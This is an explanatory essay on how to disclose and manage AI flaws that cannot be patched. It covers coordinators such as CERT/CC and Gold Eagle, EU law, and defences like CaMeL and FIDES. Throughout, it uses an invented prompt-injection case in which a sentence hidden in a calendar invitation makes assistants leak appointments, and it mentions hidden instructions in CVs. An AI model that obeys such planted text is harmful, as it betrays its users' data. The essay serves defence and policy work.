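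In 2024, CERT/CC published a "Lessons Learned" report on its experience coordinating the disclosure of flaws in machine learning systems. Longpre and colleagues cite it as a sign that established coordinators have begun to include AI in their work, but they think people who report AI flaws don't yet make full use of these coordinators.

Suppose the team confirms that Mira's sentence works on 40 assistants and notifies their makers. Larch retrains its model, Dayplan's maker adds an approval step, and Slate's maker doesn't reply. CERT/CC can still publish the vulnerability, and normally does so after 45 days or another agreed period, along with any available information on how to address it.

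CERT/CC can publish a vulnerability even if the vendor is unresponsive or no fix exists. It will also publish when there is no vendor to notify, as it did with the gradient descent advisory. Of the organisations that might receive Mira's report, it has the clearest record of accepting flaws without a patch.

Closing the case is harder than publishing it. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI's reports to work with a CISA format. They list its statuses as exploited, investigating and remediated, none of which suits a flaw that a company has mitigated but can't remove. "Remediated" might be fair for Dayplan, which now needs the user's approval, but it would be misleading for Larch 2, which may still follow a reworded sentence.

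FLARE-AI also leaves the publication date to Mira and the recipients. If she plans to publish after 30 days and CERT/CC wants 45, they have to negotiate. She can't do that through VINCE if she reported anonymously, because only someone with a linked account can take part in a case. If Slate's maker later claimed to have repaired the assistant, she couldn't dispute this within the case either. CERT/CC may also need to contact her for more detail, since FLARE-AI has six required fields and CERT/CC's own form has 13.

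The published evidence for FLARE-AI mostly concerns whether people can use the form. Security researchers tried early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found, which revealed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster responses.

### The danger of a leak

A system that collects reports of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by storing nothing by default, so a reporter can create a report and keep the only copy. But the technical appendix describes tools that let recipients retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which would require someone to store the reports after submission.

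Each recipient also keeps its own copy, and a coordinator's software can have vulnerabilities. Versions of VINCE before 3.0.9 could expose users' information to other account holders, according to vuln.today. Longpre and colleagues would limit what each recipient sees, giving full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

The general description of a flaw in a method is often already public, so a coordinator would mainly have to protect Mira's exact sentence and the list of assistants that still follow it.

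### A public record of what companies have done

Longpre had earlier led the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for a more permanent institution, an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the center as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. Ruth Appel, a lead author of the 2025 paper, explains there that flaws are often "transferable" from one system to another.

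This idea suits flaws that have no fix because it emphasises efforts. An entry on hidden instructions in calendar invitations could record that Dayplan asks for approval, that Larch has retrained its model and that Slate's maker hasn't responded. A hospital choosing an assistant could then compare the products. CWE entries and CVE records aren't designed for such comparisons.

Somebody would have to keep the record up to date, though. If the centre tracked 20 flaws across 300 products and checked each combination every three months, it would run 24,000 checks a year. It could ask developers to report their own mitigations and test only a sample, but developers would have an incentive to exaggerate. A smaller centre might do better to track only the few flaws that cause the most harm.

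The centre would also need people who are free to look for flaws. Many AI companies have terms that discourage outsiders from probing their models. A researcher who fears a ban may say nothing, or post a jailbreak anonymously on social media, where attackers see it as soon as the vendors do. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre compares the current situation to the "Wild West". The 2025 proposal therefore includes safe harbours, which are commitments not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts.

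Funding is a particular problem for a record that may have to last for decades. CISA originally sponsored VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon hosted. On 17 September 2026 CISA moved its disclosure work to VINCE-NT, a new platform that it hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). CISA is transferring active cases and expects old ones to remain available on the original system "for the foreseeable future". That may be long enough for a bug in an abandoned program, but engineers could still need an advisory on gradient descent in 2040.

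The move may also affect FLARE-AI. Organisations should now use VINCE-NT to report vulnerabilities to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026), so a connection to the original VINCE may no longer be enough to reach the agency. VINCE-NT organises its cases around a "supplier" and a "component". A report about Dayplan could name both, but one about gradient descent would have no supplier to name.

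### Sharing between competitors

Companies can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has arranged for its members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This sharing doesn't depend on a patch. If Rowan learned of Mira's sentence, it could tell Larch the same day, and both could start training their models against it. Longpre and colleagues found that developers rarely share reports, but a survey of reporting forms would probably miss private exchanges like these.

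Competition law is mainly a concern when competitors share information that helps them coordinate prices, products or output. An attack and the defence against it reveal little about any of these. But if Larch and Rowan agreed that neither would let assistants send email until they had solved prompt injection, they would be agreeing on what to sell. That would be much harder to defend in court, even if it made users safer. Companies can reduce the risk by reporting to a neutral coordinator that passes on only the technical details.

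The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some legal protection for exchanging information about cyber threats, but Congress had authorised the core protections only until 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A company that wants to rely on them after that date needs to check whether Congress has extended them.

A members' forum also leaves out most of the people who need to know. Dayplan's maker isn't a member, so it hears nothing unless Larch tells it. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Members of similar centres in banking and other industries already exchange warnings about attacks and advice on how to resist them. Such a centre could accept Mira's report without waiting for a patch, because its members could act on the advice alone, but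 it too would help only those who joined.

### Gold Eagle and software patches

The US government has since launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse with a different purpose. It is meant to handle the many vulnerabilities that people now find with AI, which are mostly ordinary software bugs. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the clearinghouse, and the White House (2026) announced it in July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer.

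Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) explains how the executive order divides the work. AI companies, or others using their models, would test software. Software companies would write patches for any flaws found, and operators of critical infrastructure would install them. This arrangement would suit PageTurner's overflow, but nobody could write the patch for a flaw in gradient descent.

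In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as a way to take in reports, check them and remove duplicates. Reports that meet its requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Mira's report on Dayplan might qualify, since Dayplan's maker can change the product. It is doubtful that Gold Eagle would accept a flaw that no supplier can patch, because the government has described the programme almost entirely in terms of finding and repairing software vulnerabilities.

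SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, even for ordinary bugs, Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work and doesn't order companies to fix anything. At launch, the government hadn't specified how it would protect sensitive data. Mayer Brown adds that the announcement left open how long participants would keep findings to themselves, and whether a software company could tell its customers about a vulnerability it had found. Such secrecy hurts customers most when there will be no patch.

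Some companies may be reluctant to report vulnerabilities. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting them to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The legal risk could be greater if the flaw has no fix. If a bank reported that attackers could mislead its fraud detector and then kept using it, the report would be evidence that the bank knew about the risk. The bank might have good reasons to keep using the detector, such as extra checks by staff, but it would have to explain them.

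Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch or mitigate first. Advice on mitigation could be useful for a flaw in a method, if the programme accepted a report of it.

### Too many reports

Any shared system could also receive more reports than its staff can read. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026 because of the many poor AI-generated reports it attracted, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Since then, the main problem for open-source projects has changed from bad reports to the number of good ones. In August the team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, said it was receiving roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a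 month, up from about nine. If each took four hours, the work would have grown from 36 hours a month to 280, enough to occupy nearly two people full time.

FLARE-AI could add to this burden because it makes a report easy to copy. A worthless report sent to ten recipients wastes ten hours if each spends an hour on it. With a transferable flaw, it would often be better to send the report to one coordinator, which could check it before telling anyone else. This would delay the warning to vendors, so a reporter who has seen attackers use the flaw should probably contact the vendors directly.

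Duplicate reports are another problem. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same vulnerabilities to the project's private security list. Duplicates are harder to recognise when they concern prompt injection, because two people can report the same weakness in completely different words. Security researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues that a reporting system should compare the meaning of reports as well as their exact text.

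This would save time but could hide important information. Suppose Larch retrains its model and somebody then reports a new sentence that still makes Dayplan reveal appointments. Software might merge this report with Mira's because the two attacks have the same effect, and the coordinator could then miss that Larch's mitigation has failed. A coordinator could avoid this by retesting the product before discarding a report that arrived after a mitigation.

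### Help for companies outside the group

Some industry groups already act before a patch exists. Chainguard, a software security company, leads a coalition called Athena, whose members pool vulnerabilities they find in open-source software. Chainguard repairs the software privately, while members that run networks and security products add other protections, even where no clean patch is ready. Infosecurity Magazine, citing Chainguard's chief executive, reports that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of them had lasting protection without a patch.

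Athena deals with flaws in program code, so its members can usually expect a patch eventually. Until then, a network filter might block a malicious file, but it would be much less reliable against Mira's sentence. The coalition's approach could still work for flaws in AI products if members shared changes to the products' permissions as well as patterns to block.

But Athena gives its members repaired software before it discloses the vulnerabilities to everyone else. Small developers outside such a group remain exposed for longer, and may face attackers who have worked out the flaw from the members' updates. Longpre and colleagues see a similar danger in their own system, FLARE-AI. Large organisations can afford to connect their software to its machine-readable reports, while smaller ones may struggle to. FLARE-AI can also send reports by email, but the company needs somebody to read them.

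A coordinator could reduce this disadvantage by publishing some advice before it publishes the attack. In Mira's case, it could immediately advise every maker of an AI assistant to require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a stranger. A two-person company could follow that advice without joining a coalition or knowing about the calendar invitation, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

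## Duties on those who build with a flawed method

A coordinator can advise every maker of an AI assistant to add an approval step but can't require it. Lawmakers and large customers sometimes can. They could hold each company responsible for how it uses the method, instead of looking for somebody to repair it. The retirement of MD5 and SHA-1, another fingerprint algorithm, is a precedent from cryptography.

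### How cryptography retired SHA-1

NIST made SHA-1 a US federal standard in 1995. In 2005, researchers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance, which is the difficulty of finding two files with the same fingerprint. Digital signatures depend on this property because a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint.

NIST already had a replacement for SHA-1, a family of algorithms called SHA-2. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 instead after 2010. It also ran a public competition for another alternative, SHA-3, which it published in 2015. The Internet Engineering Task Force advised against using MD5 for signatures in 2011.

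The move away from SHA-1 was slow, even with a replacement available. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, kept issuing certificates based on SHA-1 until the end of 2016, according to SecurityWeek. NIST has set 31 December 2030, 25 years after the attack, as the end date for all protective uses of SHA-1. The federal government will not buy cryptographic modules that still use it after that date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*, so a supplier that ignored NIST's advice would lose a large customer.

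Very little of this carries over to machine learning. A programmer can replace SHA-1 with SHA-2, and a testing laboratory can check which one a product uses. Gradient descent has no similar replacement. Adversarial training comes closest, but it is only a partial defence, so a laboratory could confirm that a developer had used it and still not know whether the model would resist a new attack. No standards body has the position in machine learning that NIST has in cryptography, either. NIST could instruct federal agencies about classifiers, but it would have no replacement to recommend.

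The SHA-1 precedent is still useful in one respect, because NIST retired the algorithm for some uses before others, starting with those the attack threatened. NIST allowed exceptions along the way, such as generating random numbers and checking old signatures (NIST, 2022). A government could similarly forbid its agencies to rely on an image classifier alone wherever strangers can alter the images, without restricting other uses. The agencies would need another way to do those jobs, perhaps by posting a guard at the door, but the rule would not have to wait for a better training method.

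### What a builder can do without a fix

Companies that use language models have more options, because much of the danger comes from what surrounds the model. David C recommends a rule from a public discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger who sends an email shouldn't be able to search the recipient's files, so a model shouldn't be able to search them while reading that email.

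Dongol (2026) proves a version of this idea in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, which compares an agent with an imaginary twin whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the twin would not also leak. An agent meets this standard if, the first time it reads something untrusted, it permanently loses every tool that an attacker could misuse. The proof assumes that each injected instruction uses a tool only once and that the points at which the model obeys are fixed in advance, but neither has to hold in a real attack.

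The rule also makes an assistant much less useful, because an assistant that has read one email can't send anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that keep the assistant more useful. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

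The strictest design keeps all untrusted text away from the model. A customer service chatbot might choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and never see the results. A related design deletes untrusted text after it has been used. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

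Other designs let the model read untrusted text but limit its effects. An agent can fix its list of actions before it reads anything, so a hidden instruction can't add to it. Or it can give each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a simple answer, such as whether a file is an invoice. The second design would partly protect the recruiter whose model scores CVs. An applicant could still raise their own score with a hidden instruction, but couldn't lower anyone else's, because no model would read two CVs together.

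Builders can also watch for failed attacks. David C points out that attackers will probably need several tries to perfect an injection, so a run of blocked or failed tool calls may give early warning of a successful one.

These measures do little for products like the face recogniser that unlocks a door. Its maker can also require a card, but that mostly means relying less on the recogniser.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

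*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data inside a language model as an open research problem, and does not settle whether it is possible. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates the two outside the model instead.

Dayplan, the invented assistant that Mira hijacked with a sentence in a calendar invitation, shows how this works. Its user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John. One language model, which sees only this request, writes a short program with three steps:

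1. Read today's calendar.
2. Have a second language model, which has no tools, turn the entries into a tidy list.
3. Email the list to John.

Ordinary software then runs the program. Mira's sentence reaches only the second model. The sentence can't add a fourth step or change the address, because the first model finished the program before anything opened the calendar. It can still corrupt the list, so John might receive a false schedule.

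Some requests leave details to be filled in later. If the user had asked Dayplan to send the schedule to whoever requested it that morning, Dayplan would have taken the address from an email, which a stranger could have written. The software therefore also has to track where each piece of data came from.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain this tracking in detail for FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft. Each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

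$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both. A strict email policy would allow a message to be sent only if the decision to send it depends on trusted data alone and every recipient may read everything in it.

FIDES stores untrusted text in numbered variables, so the model that plans the work sees a name like "email 3" instead of the email. This is a problem when the next step depends on the email's contents, such as when the user wants a calendar entry for every meeting request. FIDES can then use a second model to check the email and return only yes or no to the planning model. An attacker can still force the wrong answer, but can't use it to send the planning model an instruction.

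### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public collection of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, although the automatic scoring counted three that Costa and colleagues inspected and judged harmless. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text was enough to stop most attacks, but the guarantee came from the checks.

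Without an attack, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks, averaged over the four settings, and FIDES completed 50%. The loss was worst where a document's contents determine the next step. Many banking tasks, for example, involve reading a file and following its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, and the ordinary agent completed 98.8%. A better model recovered some of the loss. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, both old models by 2026 standards.

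The perfect security score is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company that builds a real assistant has no list of the attacks it will face, so it has to guess which data a stranger might control. If it wrongly trusts the location field of a calendar invitation, the checks will not stop an attack placed in that field.

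*CapLite* (2026) compares CaMeL across 15 models. It introduces a rival defence for small language models, so its results for that defence need some caution.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | about 27% | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

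CaMeL let through 20 attacks in 13,935 attempts, or about one in 700. The defences that completed more tasks also let through far more attacks. CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an agent with no defence, which needed 28,000. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL and IPIGuard took between ten and a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. At that rate, a 12-second job would take between two and twenty minutes.

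A builder can also take on these burdens and gain little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a computer's command line, and tested each on five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the results were indistinguishable from those of an agent with no defence. The finding applies only to these adaptations, but a small company is more likely to adapt a published design than to rebuild it faithfully. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies another weakness. Tracking protects data only along the paths it covers, and the paper gives two examples in CaMeL's own programming language where information escapes it.

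Even so, these designs are by far the best protection available for an assistant that reads strangers' messages and can act on them. Training makes a model harder to mislead, while CaMeL limits the damage when an attacker succeeds anyway, and would still do so if attackers found new wording.

### Advice and bills in the United States

Few companies will give up a third of their product's usefulness unless they are required to. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (Dempsey and Grotto, 2021) urged the US government to apply its existing policies on software vulnerabilities to AI.

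*Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) explains why Dempsey and Grotto wanted existing policies to mention AI by name, at least for a while. AI models are software, so the policies should already cover them, but people had treated AI as a special case for so long that many would not realise this without an explicit mention. Dempsey and Grotto suggested that CISA declare that its disclosure directive, which binds federal agencies, covers AI systems. They also wanted AI included in NIST's guidance on software supply chains, in government contracts and in software bills of materials.

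Some of this has happened, though not necessarily because of their paper. The G7 countries published guidance on bills of materials for AI in 2026, and the CVE Program no longer lets a numbering authority reject a report merely because the product uses AI. Vendors have been slower, and four years after the paper, most of those that Piao and colleagues examined still had no disclosure policy that mentioned AI.

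Most of these recommendations help when a vendor can receive a report and repair something. The one most relevant to method-level flaws applies to agencies that use AI. Dempsey and Grotto wanted the White House budget office to enforce a December 2020 executive order that required agencies to identify their AI systems and replace or switch off any that were not secure and reliable. This makes the user responsible and doesn't depend on a patch. But no image classifier is completely secure, so agencies would still need a way to decide which uses were safe enough.

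The U.S. Congress considered a narrower measure, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act (*S. 4230*). Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced it on 1 May 2024, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2024), the bill would have required NIST to update the National Vulnerability Database, and CISA to update the CVE Program or develop a new process for tracking voluntary reports of AI vulnerabilities. A new process might have covered flaws that did not belong to a specific product. But the bill dealt with record-keeping and voluntary reporting, so no company would have had to change a product in response to a report. The Record also noted that NIST had warned of backlogs in processing ordinary bugs for the database.

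### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. After a postponement in 2026, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

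Article 15 requires the measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, but they don't have to succeed every time, so a system isn't illegal just because it has a flaw that nobody can remove. This is sensible, but it leaves providers unsure how much is enough. The tool that scores CVs would be a high-risk system. Its maker could give each CV to a separate model, search for hidden text and have a person check the highest scores, and an applicant might still gain a few points with a well-worded sentence. Whether the maker had done enough would then depend largely on what similar companies do, and there is no settled practice yet.

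The list of high-risk uses also doesn't closely match the danger from prompt injection. A general email assistant that can forward its user's files would usually fall outside the list, although a hidden instruction could do more harm there than in the CV scorer.

### A ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products, including most connected devices and software that companies sell in the EU. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a website. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

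Annex I of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could ban every product that contains an image classifier. Adversarial examples affect every competing product, and they are a known vulnerability because CERT/CC published an advisory on them in 2020.

The word "exploitable" narrows the ban considerably. Sorena AI's *Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch* explains that the Act doesn't require a product to be free of all vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. The tomato sorter in its locked shed would pass. A face-recognition lock is harder to justify, since anyone can walk up to it wearing specially made glasses. Neither the lock's maker nor its rivals can buy a classifier without the flaw.

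The maker might look for an exception, since the requirement applies "where applicable", on the basis of a risk assessment. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* explain that a manufacturer can set aside a requirement about a product's properties if the requirement is incompatible with the nature of the product and the manufacturer justifies this in writing. The closest example in the FAQs is a product that has to follow an outdated standard to work with other products. Its manufacturer must deal with the risk by other means, such as restricting the product to trusted environments or warning users.

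That seems a good model for a method-level flaw. The maker of the lock could sell it for interior doors in buildings that already have a guard, and say so in the instructions. The maker of an email assistant would have a weaker case, because even if every language model is by nature open to prompt injection, the maker chose to let the assistant forward files without approval.

Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) describes the guidance on the Act that the Commission published in July 2026. Under the guidance, a manufacturer that can't repair a vulnerability at once should weigh the danger against any genuine reason for delay, such as a later release that would fix several problems together. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons for leaving a known vulnerability unrepaired. A separate playbook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,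 lets manufacturers accept a risk for a defined period if they record their reasons, name someone responsible and set a date to review the decision.

All this advice assumes that a repair will arrive eventually. ENISA expects manufacturers to track each accepted risk until a new release fixes the problem. If the flaw is in a method, a manufacturer might renew the same acceptance every year for as long as it sells the product. The renewals would still be useful if somebody checked each time whether a better defence had appeared, but they could also become paperwork that nobody reads.

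### What companies have to report

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. A manufacturer must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It files the report on a platform run by ENISA, which also opened on 11 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026).

The duty starts with an actual attack, so nobody has to report merely that their product contains a neural network. If criminals used Mira's sentence to steal appointments from Dayplan's users, Dayplan's maker would have 24 hours to report it, assuming that the Act covers Dayplan. The makers of the other 299 assistants built on the same model would not have to report anything until somebody attacked their products too. They would benefit from a warning, but whether they got one would depend on what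 the authorities did with the first report.

As with CVE records, the question is whether rewording the sentence creates a new vulnerability. If the vulnerability is Dayplan's ability to send email without approval, its maker has already reported it, but if each wording counts separately, the maker could be filing reports every week.

Manufacturers who find a vulnerability in a component must also tell its supplier. Dayplan's maker might have to tell Larch about a weakness in the Larch 2 model, and doing so could help every other company that uses the model. If the weakness were in next-token prediction itself, Larch would have no supplier to tell.

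Liability law may be the stronger incentive. Freshfields explains that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by the lack of a security update that it could have supplied. The rule covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. No company could have supplied an update that made language models immune to prompt injection, but many could have supplied one that required approval before an assistant sent a file. A court that took this view would hold a company liable for harm that such an update would have prevented.

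### Who should bear the cost

Duties like these fall on companies that didn't create the flaw and can't remove it. Two people who build an assistant on somebody else's language model can't change how the model reads text, and they may not know how its developer trained it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that fixes for machine learning in general would be slower and less complete than for ordinary software, and that responsibility would shift from vendors towards users because vendors couldn't secure their own systems. If that happens, the hospital that buys an assistant may end up with a problem that neither the assistant's maker nor the model's developer can solve.

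Only the people close to the deployment know what could go wrong. Larch can't know that Dayplan can send email, or that a particular hospital has connected Dayplan to its patient records. Even if Larch did everything possible to make its model resistant, somebody else would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable in that hospital.

Both points are right, and they are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls. Larch would train its model to resist injections and publish the results of tests by outsiders. Dayplan's maker would limit what the assistant can do without approval, and the hospital would decide which records to connect. None of them would be responsible for the method itself. But the hospital can do its part only if the other two tell it what they have done, which is a good reason to make that disclosure compulsory.

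There is also a case for making these duties legal rather than voluntary. If Dayplan adopts a design like FIDES and completes half of its users' requests, while Slate leaves out the checks and completes five in six, most customers will choose Slate, because they will notice failed requests every day but may never notice a theft of their files. A duty that applied to both would remove Slate's advantage. The Cyber Resilience Act only partly does this, because Slate's maker might avoid the duty by offering its assistant only as a website.

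Small companies could still find the work hard to afford. If each of the 300 assistants built on Larch 2 needed three weeks of an engineer's time to add a system that tracks data, the total would be 900 weeks, or about 17 years, mostly spent solving the same problem. Larch could build the system once and supply it with the model at a much lower total cost. Regulators could encourage this by putting more of the duty on companies that supply models to many others.

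Research on the method is harder to fund. A company that discovered a secure way to train classifiers would benefit its competitors nearly as much as itself, unless it kept the discovery secret, in which case most products would stay vulnerable. Large developers spend heavily on making their own models more resistant, but a lasting repair would be worth far more to the public than to any one of them, so the usual argument for public funding applies well here. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act would have made a modest start with a centre at the National Security Agency that gave companies and academics a test bed for research.

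The competition that produced SHA-3 is a more ambitious model. NIST organised it while SHA-2 was still sound, and in 2015 told agencies that they did not need to switch, so the public had paid for a replacement before anyone needed it. But the entrants all knew what a good fingerprint algorithm had to do. The organisers of a competition for robust classifiers would first have to settle which changes to a picture should not affect its classification, and those of one for language models, when a sentence counts as an instruction. Public money might do most good at first by paying skilled attackers to test published defences, since most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had looked secure until somebody attacked them properly.
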